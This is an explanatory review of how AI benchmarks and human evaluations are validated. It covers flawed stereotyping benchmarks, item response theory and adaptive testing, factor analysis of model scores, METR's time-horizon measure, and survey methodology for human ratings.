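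*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to four NLP benchmarks for stereotyping. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs mostly check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. WinoBias and Winogender check whether a system links pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item that begins with someone saying they like Norwegian salmon. The model then has to choose between a sentence about an exchange student who excels at art and drama and one about an exchange student who excels at football. StereoSet's developers labelled this a test of racial stereotypes, but it isn't clear which stereotype it could reveal.

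Four of the researchers inspected the tests independently, merged their lists of problems, and labelled random samples of 100 tests from each dataset, or all 120 in the case of Winogender. They estimated how many tests had no problems, and how many had at most basic ones such as typos or mismatched sentence structure:

| Benchmark | No problems | At most basic problems |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 6% | 10% |
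| StereoSet, choosing a next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Most of these tests have problems that proofreading would not fix. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one. A StereoSet item tests whether a model prefers "caring" or "mean" after "the mother was", but it never mentions fathers, so it misses the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers. The scoring is also flawed because both benchmarks treat a 50% preference for stereotypes as ideal, so a model could score badly on pairs in which it would almost never write either sentence.

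Crowdworkers wrote the material for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, while researchers wrote the items for WinoBias and Winogender. This might explain some of the difference, but WinoBias and Winogender also cover a narrower subject, gender and occupations, which is easier to define. Blodgett and colleagues counted flawed items but did not measure how much the flaws changed any model's score. They also estimated the percentages using their own list of problems. Still, readers can check the examples, and many are hard to defend.

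### One concept through four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, turned this line of work into a procedure in their 2025 paper *Position*, which treats the evaluation of generative AI as social science measurement. They adapted the procedure from a measurement framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. Political scientists have long had to measure concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy. The framework has four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

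In the paper's main example, a team wants to know how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups. The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning", for every social group. Some of these meanings contradict each other, since a remark that one person finds demeaning may seem like a compliment to another.

To get a systematised concept, the team chooses a definition and works out what the concept would look like in text. It might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might draw on research in social psychology and sociolinguistics for a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is called an indicator. The team also has to specify how to combine the indicators, here by adding them up, before it implements any of this.

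The measurement instruments are the practical tools used for counting. The team could hire sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who are likely to cost the least but may need more training. The team also writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, tests them, and sets up a procedure for adding up the counts.

The measurements are the resulting numbers, one for each output. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Workers over 40 are deadwood and a cancer on this company." A rater counts one comparison with an object and one with a disease, so the output gets a 2. The team can then add up the numbers for a sample of outputs.

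Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments. A team that did this might ask raters, "Is this text demeaning?" Each rater would then have to decide what "demeaning" means, and their definitions might differ. For example, some people with disabilities object to being called "inspirational" for living ordinary lives. Suppose two chatbots each produce 100 replies. Chatbot A compares people to animals or objects in ten replies and never uses "inspirational" in this way. Chatbot B makes such comparisons in two replies and calls disabled people inspirational in another twelve. Raters who count only the comparisons as demeaning will find A worse, with ten demeaning replies to B's two. Raters who also count "inspirational" will find B worse, with fourteen to A's ten.

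The team needs to decide whether "inspirational" counts before it can check the raters' answers. Hiring more raters wouldn't settle that question. High agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the raters might all share one definition while the people reading the results assume the other.

A written definition also makes it easier to interpret a failed check. If the raters and an automatic classifier count the same listed patterns but get different results, one of the instruments is probably faulty. If the classifier was built to detect stereotyping instead, the disagreement might only mean that stereotyping and demeaning text differ. A written definition also lets more people take part, since someone with a disability can object to the list of patterns without understanding the scoring code.

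Wallach and colleagues answer several objections, including that researchers have no time or budget to talk to social scientists. They reply that a team can use the framework without consulting social scientists, though they recommend it when the concept is closely tied to society and the stakes are high. They acknowledge that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work. They support the framework with reasoning and examples, but offer no experiment showing that teams that follow all four levels build better benchmarks than teams that don't.

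### Disagreement about what establishes validity

A team can define its concept clearly and still measure something else. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial website. The scores are stable, but the highest-scoring models were trained on that website. They have memorised solutions, so their scores are poor evidence that they can code.

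Most researchers would reject this benchmark as a test of coding ability, though for different reasons. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity from psychology. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. The coding benchmark fails because memorisation causes the differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. The evidence might support a claim about problems from the tutorial site, but it would not support one about programming in general.

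Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account of construct validity relies on a nomological network, a theory of how constructs relate to each other and to observations. The theory might predict that scores on a coding test rise with scores on other coding tests but have little relation to scores on tests of an unrelated ability. If the actual scores don't follow this pattern, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

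Freiesleben argues that benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning need a network of this kind. He thinks the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, and research into models' inner workings has mainly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane's approach gives researchers little help in deciding what reasoning is. Freiesleben had used that approach in his work with Zezulka, but for narrower questions, such as whether results on one set of images show progress in image classification.

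For reasoning, he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, partly named after the psychologist who designed the ALPAC experiment. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a logic puzzle, and measure reasoning by a weighted average of the scores. They would then check whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores, as the theory predicts, and whether they are unrelated to emotional intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly calls for formal statistical models of benchmark scores.

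Failed predictions are hard to interpret. Some studies suggest that language models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory scores. This could mean that the benchmarks are poor, or that the human theory doesn't fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but if researchers always blamed the benchmark, no result could count against applying a human theory to machines.

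Success would not settle the matter either, because different networks can predict identical data. The Stanford chapter makes this point with four tests, two for each of two abilities. Suppose that tests of the same ability correlate at 0.64 and tests of different abilities at 0.32. Two related abilities could produce this pattern: if each test correlates at 0.8 with its own ability and the abilities correlate at 0.5, then

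0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

But one general ability behind all four tests, plus a separate skill for each pair, could produce the same correlations. If the general ability accounts for 0.32 of the variance in every test and the separate skill for another 0.32, then tests in the same pair correlate at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and tests from different pairs at 0.32. Collecting more scores on these four tests can't show which theory is right. The chapter suggests that researchers use interventions, such as changing a model's training and seeing which scores change. This is far easier to do with a model than with a person.

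Researchers also lack trusted benchmarks to compare new ones with. If a new reasoning benchmark disagrees with an old one, the old one may be flawed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tries to get around this by checking whether, among 56 benchmarks, those said to measure similar concepts agree with one another and differ from the rest. This avoids depending on any single benchmark, but a group could still agree because its members share a flaw.

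### Can benchmarks rank models without a clear construct?

In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agrees with the familiar complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world. But he points out that researchers advanced machine learning for decades by competing on benchmarks. He attributes this progress to benchmarks being good at ranking models, even though the scores themselves don't carry over from one dataset to another.

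The best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers had compared models for nearly a decade using ImageNet, a large, carefully curated collection of labelled pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, which matched ImageNet only in size and number of categories. They took its pictures from a noisy crawl of the web and selected them by their captions alone. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the models ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and that each model's relative improvement over its predecessors was also the same. Researchers could therefore usefully compare model designs on ImageNet without a theory of what it means to recognise an image.

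This is a strong argument against the view that a benchmark without a well-defined construct is worthless. However, all the models in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data. Companies train language models on different and often secret data, and some models will have been trained on more material resembling a given test. Hardt says that this threatens the validity of rankings, because a worse model may rank higher only because it had more of this material in its training data.

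Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how closely 24 benchmarks agreed in their rankings of 61 language models. They used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 for the models as released, which means that two benchmarks agreed on roughly 76% of pairs on average, ignoring ties. Even two mathematics benchmarks reached only 0.55.

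The researchers then gave every model the same preparation by training it on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it, which produced 1,464 versions of the models. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement between the mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reported a similar improvement for two mathematics benchmarks without a separate training set.

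Rankings of language models can be consistent too, but only after work that isn't part of ordinary leaderboards. The new rankings compare what Zhang and colleagues call the models' potential, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes. A university that wants a chatbot for its students next week instead needs to know how the released versions behave. The study covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and used mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, so its results may not extend to long answers from the largest models.

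After the extra training, benchmarks from different subjects often agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same subject, and a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This agreement helps show which model is better overall, but it makes specific abilities harder to identify. If mathematics and medicine benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, a high rank in mathematics is weak evidence of any specifically mathematical ability. A psychologist would call this poor discriminant validity, unless a theory predicted such a strong general factor. Researchers who want to claim that a model is good at reasoning in particular still have to explain how reasoning differs from other abilities.

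Leaderboards that combine many tasks are even less stable. Hardt compares them to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates, and notes that adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

Some decisions also need more than a ranking. A university has to know whether a chatbot is safe enough for its students, and the safest of five chatbots may still be unsafe. For contested harms, even the ranking can depend on how the harm is defined, as it does for chatbots A and B. Giving both chatbots identical training before the test would make the comparison fairer, but the university would still have to decide whether calling a disabled student "inspirational" counts as demeaning.

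## What does psychometrics add to benchmark scores?

Once researchers agree on what a benchmark should measure, they have to turn thousands of right and wrong answers into a score. Most report accuracy, the share of questions a model answered correctly. Accuracy depends on which questions the developers included, and it gives a question that almost every model gets right the same weight as one that only the best models can answer. Exam boards have a similar problem when scoring students, and researchers in educational testing have been working on it since at least the 1950s.

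### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. Test developers use it for exams such as the SAT and the GRE, as Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) explain in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. In a common version with two parameters per question, the probability of a correct answer is

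P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set the average of a reference group to 0 and measure ability in standard deviations from it. To fit the model, they collect many test-takers' answers to the same questions and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable.

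Suppose a test has four questions, all with b = 0. Two are blunt, with a = 0.5, and two are sharp, with a = 2. Model X answers only the sharp questions correctly and Model Y only the blunt ones, so both have an accuracy of 50%. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer at three levels of ability:

| Question | θ = −0.86 | θ = 0 | θ = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt (a = 0.5) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
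| Sharp (a = 2) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

A correct answer to a highly discriminating question is good evidence of high ability, because a model with an ability score of 0.86 is more than five times as likely to give one as a model with a score of −0.86. For a weakly discriminating question, it is only about one and a half times as likely.

To estimate X's ability, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of its four results, which gives P(sharp)² × (1 − P(blunt))², and looks for the θ that makes the product largest. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate. Some calculus shows that the best θ is the one at which the discriminations of the correctly answered questions add up to the same total as a × P over all four questions:

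Model X: 2 + 2 = 4·P(sharp) + P(blunt)

Model Y: 0.5 + 0.5 = 4·P(sharp) + P(blunt)

The first equation holds at about θ = 0.86, where the right side is 4 × 0.85 + 0.61, or roughly 4. The second holds at about −0.86. In effect, each correct answer earns points equal to the question's discrimination, so X gets 4 points out of 5 and Y gets 1.

Four answers are too few to establish the gap between 0.86 and −0.86. Each question contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, which adds up to about 1.15 for either model. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that total, or 0.93. This gives a 95% interval from about −1.0 to 2.7 for X and from −2.7 to 1.0 for Y, though both are rough with so few questions. X's answers are only 1.8 times as probable at its estimated ability as at 0. If the researcher assumes beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, as Lalor and colleagues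 do, the most probable values shrink to about ±0.5.

Item response theory gives more weight to questions with higher discrimination, meaning those that better separate test-takers along whatever dimension the questions share. If most questions in a reasoning benchmark happen to reward familiarity with multiple-choice tests, the question that best detects this familiarity will get the most weight. Adding questions would make the estimates more precise, but the weights would still need checking because item response theory can't show that the shared dimension is reasoning.

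### People and models as test-takers

Lalor and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use item response theory in NLP. They applied it to textual entailment, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They took 180 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. All five original raters had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 crowdworkers labeled each half.

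The researchers removed sentence pairs that didn't fit the statistical model or barely separated people of different abilities. One of these described a couple standing "back to back in formal attire" and asked whether two people were facing away from each other. They found no usable model for the entailment pairs on which a rater had disagreed, so they dropped all of those. They kept 124 of the 180 pairs.

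They then tested a neural network. On entailment pairs with unanimous labels, it was 96.5% accurate, but its estimated ability was only at the 45th percentile of the crowdworkers, who had also found these pairs easy. On contradictions with a dissenting rater, it was 78.9% accurate, but its estimated ability was at the 96th percentile. The accuracies cover more pairs than the ability estimates, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much a raw percentage can depend on the difficulty of the test.

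Recruiting a thousand people for every 90 questions is expensive, and later researchers have often used published results from language models instead. An ability of 0 on Lalor and colleagues' scale is that of an average crowdworker, but on a scale fitted to models it is that of an average model in the sample. A high score on a scale fitted to models therefore doesn't show that a model is better than people.

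Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied the argument to leaderboards in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021). Like the 2016 paper, it appeared at an NLP conference. NLP researchers were now applying a method from psychometrics to their own tests. In the 2016 paper, Lalor and colleagues list their universities but not their disciplines, so we can't tell from it alone whether a psychometrician helped design the study.

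### Shorter tests

A tester can use fewer questions by matching their difficulty to the test-taker's ability, because a question is most informative when the two are equal. P is then 0.5 and the information is a²/4, which is 1 for a sharp question (a = 2) and 0.0625 for a blunt one (a = 0.5). A standard error of 0.25 requires total information of 16, which takes 16 well-matched sharp questions or 256 well-matched blunt ones.

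Some methods give every model the same small set of questions. tinyBenchmarks (Polo et al., 2024) has a version with 100 questions per benchmark, and metabench (Kipnis et al., 2025) averages 143. An adaptive test instead chooses each question based on the previous answers. Researchers in educational testing were already developing such tests in the 1980s.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. To test a new model, their program picks the question that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability. It updates the estimate after each answer and stops after a set number of questions. The questions generally get harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

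They tried this on six models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each from different stages of its training. To test validity, they used a version's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same capability, such as commonsense reasoning. They also measured how much the scores jumped around from one version to the next. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table:

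| Questions per benchmark | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in predicted rank** | | | | |
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| **Jumps between versions** | | | | |
| Random questions, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
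| Random questions, estimated ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions predicted models' ranks slightly better than 500 random ones. At 50 questions or more, most of the improvement in prediction came from scoring models by estimated ability instead of accuracy. Scores were also steadier, mainly because the questions were chosen adaptively. With 500 questions, adaptive selection hardly improved the predictions further, but it still cut the jumps in scores by about half.

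These results help explain an earlier dispute. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues wrote of a "false promise" of item response theory because methods based on it made scores less steady. Hofmann and colleagues found the same for fixed sets of questions. The jumps in scores measured 30.5 with tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for accuracy on 100 random questions and 6.1 for 100 adaptive ones. The cause seems to be giving every model the same short test, since a set that suits a half-trained model is too easy for a fully trained one.

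Adaptive selection also avoided nearly all mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. When the answer key is wrong, good models lose points for correct answers, so the question appears to discriminate poorly and the program rarely picks it. But a sound question can also discriminate poorly because it covers something the other questions don't. Avoiding such questions may narrow the test, much as selecting questions to raise Cronbach's alpha does.

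The savings can be even larger in safety testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with results from 192 models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions were enough to reproduce the score, which reduced the amount of testing by 97 to 99%. But a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score also reproduces its flaws. If the full benchmark rates models as safer because they refuse often, the ten-question version will too.

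Adaptive tests also need regular maintenance. If none of the 102 models could answer certain questions, the fitted scale gives those questions the same maximum difficulty. The test would soon give a much stronger model these questions, and would have trouble measuring how much stronger it was. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the scale with new results. Refitting matters most for laboratories testing their best models.

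### What lies behind many scores

Hofmann and colleagues estimated one ability for each benchmark. Researchers who want to know how many abilities lie behind a whole collection of benchmarks can use factor analysis, which represents each score as

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error.

A factor is an unobserved quantity on which models differ, and a loading measures how strongly a factor is related to a particular benchmark. In an exploratory analysis, a program estimates all the loadings from the correlations between scores. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide in advance which factors should affect which benchmarks and then check whether the data fit.

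Social scientists did much of the early psychometric work on language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis in social data science by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, describes two such studies. In one, published in 2023, Burnell and colleagues, led by a cognitive scientist, found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three factors fit the scores poorly by the usual standards of social science, as the researchers had expected with so few models.

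In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried a confirmatory analysis of 591 models based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben suggests as a starting point for measuring reasoning. They couldn't get the abilities in the theory to fit the scores acceptably, so they settled on two factors. One, which they called "artificial general ability", loaded heavily on every benchmark and accounted for about 66% of the variance. This is only one attempt with one set of benchmarks, but it suggests that theories of human ability may not transfer easily to models.

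Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size. Language models generally do better on benchmarks as their number of parameters grows, a pattern that computer scientists describe with scaling laws. No comparable design feature predicts people's test scores, so psychologists' methods do not account for one. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. The statistical model also uses an S-shaped curve from item response theory instead of the straight line in ordinary factor analysis.

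The data covered 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In Kearns's version of the analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that model size had made a single factor appear dominant.

Kearns's other results make that conclusion doubtful. An analysis with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than size, probably broke up the dominant factor. Size does explain part of the overlap between tasks, since controlling for it lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation is still substantial, but differences in training data or methods might account for much of it.

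Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, and compared the results with those of a method developed by computer scientists. That method combines scaling laws with principal component analysis, a related technique that doesn't account for measurement error. Kearns's average prediction error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the other method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Combining ideas from the two fields was sensible, but these results don't yet show that doing so improves prediction.

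A factor that fits the data well may still not be an ability. It could reflect model size, how much training material resembled the benchmarks, or how well models handle a certain answer format. Factors can still show differences that a single score hides. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm explained most of the variation between models on safety benchmarks. A laboratory that reported only an average safety score could raise that score by making its model refuse more often, without making the model more truthful.

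Another objection is that language models don't form the kind of sample psychologists usually try to collect. Psychologists try to recruit people who represent a larger population, and they assume that one person's answers don't depend on another's, but language models are often adapted from the same base model. The leaderboard Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and dropped all but 591, partly because so many were redundant. If a thousand models inherit the same strengths in mathematics and coding from one base model, the correlation between their scores in the two subjects may reflect that base model's training more than how the two abilities are related.

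It is also unclear what population the models would represent. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and each generation soon replaces the last. The usual statistics for judging fit treat each model as independent evidence, so they can make results look more certain than they are. Researchers can still use factors to summarise a particular collection of models, but they would need to find a factor again in other model families and later generations before calling it a general property of language models.

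### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses a model's ability in a familiar unit, the time that tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR did this for a set of 228 tasks, most of them related to software. Several engineers attempted each task, typically making about four attempts in total, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's value instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's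 original method fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For an imaginary model with α = 3 and β = 0.6, it is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success only for tasks of about 6.5 minutes, so a model with a half-hour horizon can't reliably do half-hour jobs.

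The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is a form of item response theory. The right side of the formula equals β(α/β − log₂(t)), so α/β acts as the ability, log₂(t) as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. The main change is that difficulty comes from people's working times instead of the models' answers. The Lexile framework in educational testing is a precedent, since it ties reading ability to an external scale.

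In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since become much faster. A year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), nearly four doublings in a year.

By then, the strongest models could do nearly all of METR's tasks. In January, METR (2026) had acknowledged that even its recently updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and said it was working to raise the ceiling of its measurements. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had far fewer very long tasks than short ones. Item response theory explains the wide interval. When a model almost always succeeds, its probability of success, P, is close to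 1 and P(1 − P) is close to zero, so easy tasks add little information about its ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong contributor writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, but the time between doublings stays the same. The doubling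 time could still be wrong if METR had recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again among longer tasks.

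A horizon is also an average over tasks that can differ greatly. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, its repeated attempts at the same task would have had the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. A model with a two-hour horizon will therefore tend to succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, and a manager can't tell which from the horizon alone.

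The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and another group's work on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents also performed substantially worse in follow-up work when METR assessed their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A long time horizon on automatically scored tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can do other work of the same length.

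## What does survey methodology change about human ratings?

Evaluators still need people's ratings for work that no program can score reliably. A team testing a university's chatbot might show someone a reply and ask, "How helpful is this, from 1 to 5?" This is a survey question. Survey methodology is the study of how sampling, question wording and the manner of asking affect people's answers, and NLP researchers can draw on its decades of evidence about how errors arise in those answers.

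### Rating as answering a question

Survey methodologists commonly divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling the relevant information, forming a judgement and mapping that judgement to one of the options. Suppose the chatbot's reply explains how to apply for an extension but gives the wrong deadline. A rater may take "helpful" to mean polite. Someone who has already read forty replies may skim this one and miss the deadline. A more careful rater may notice the error but be unsure how much to count it against otherwise clear instructions. Two people who both think "good, with one bad mistake" may still choose 2 and 4.

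Small changes in wording can also affect answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) give the example that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although both questions are about the same policy. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, so wording is a particular concern when asking raters about helpfulness. Respondents also satisfice, meaning that they settle for an answer that is good enough, and some will answer incorrectly to shorten the survey. If choosing "unhelpful" opens a box that asks for an explanation, raters may start choosing "helpful" to avoid writing one.

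Survey methodologists organise such problems in a framework called total survey error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists its components, which fall under measurement (what happens when people answer) and representation (who answers). Applied to the chatbot, they look like this:

| Component | Type | How it could affect the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Measurement | The question captures politeness, but the team wants to know about usefulness |
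| Measurement error | Measurement | Raters tire, misread the scale or favour the reply they see first |
| Processing | Measurement | The team loads the wrong chatbot's replies |
| Coverage | Representation | The recruitment website has no members from some groups of students |
| Sampling | Representation | The few people drawn happen to be unusually patient |
| Nonresponse | Representation | People who dislike chatbots decline to take part |

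The framework also separates variable error, which averages out, from bias, which doesn't, as with the overstated heights on dating websites. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the wording raises everyone's rating by 0.3, the typical error of an average of n ratings is

√(0.3² + 1²/n).

With 25 raters the error is 0.36 points, and with 2,500 it is 0.30, so the team would pay for a hundred times as many ratings to remove only a sixth of the error. A bias that affects two chatbots equally cancels out when the team compares them, so the ranking can still be correct even if the question is poor. The bias won't cancel out if raters are impressed by long replies and only one of the chatbots writes them.

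### What earlier human evaluations recorded

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at two specialist meetings on text generation. Of these, 165 included a human evaluation, and together they contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. The researchers worked out, as far as they could, what each paper had asked its raters, and concluded that the 204 names covered 71 distinct qualities. Papers that evaluated "fluency" used the word in 15 different senses, including grammaticality, readability and sounding human.

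Readers often couldn't tell which idea a paper had used. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and didn't print the question for 311. Fifty questions covered two or more qualities, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Survey designers call such questions double-barrelled and avoid them, because a rater who finds a text grammatical but unreadable has no good way to answer.

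The figures of 71 and 15 are rough. In a test on ten other papers, the five researchers who agreed best with their colleagues reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 when they classified the qualities (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They attributed the low agreement partly to the papers, which often contained too little information to classify the qualities.

The British-funded ReproHum project set out to test whether human evaluations give the same results when repeated. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for experiments that partner laboratories could repeat. The researchers began with 177 papers from a leading NLP conference and journal. They removed those without a new human evaluation, and a few that would have cost over $2,000 or needed specialists such as doctors,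 which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these had enough public information for a repeat, so the researchers wrote to the authors. They heard back about 45 papers and got enough details for 20. Often a graduate student had run the experiment and since moved on, and nobody had kept the files.

Those 20 papers contained 28 experiments. None had a training session for raters and only one had a practice session, whereas Carroll had given his raters an hour of practice in the 1960s. The project's researchers chose six experiments to repeat, then found errors or design flaws in five of them. They dropped their plan to compare each repeat with the original. Instead, they planned to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, then run it twice and compare the two results.

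A year later, Thomson, Reiter and Belz reported in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that every experiment the project had selected had flaws. Some teams had loaded the wrong outputs for raters to judge, excluded participants or answers ad hoc, or published incorrect numbers. Better questions wouldn't have prevented these careless mistakes, but a trial run might have caught some of them.

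A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), collects earlier attempts to repeat human evaluations. No repeat ranked the systems in the original order on every quality. Of 13 rankings on single qualities or for single groups of raters, three matched the original exactly and three were completely reversed. The reversals may be due to chance. The scores as well as the ranks correlated at exactly −1, which suggests that only two systems were compared, and two similar systems can easily swap places. Results were more repeatable for simple questions. When raters only had to identify which of two positions a text took, the spread between original and repeated scores was about 6% of their average, compared with 12% to 39% for most other qualities.

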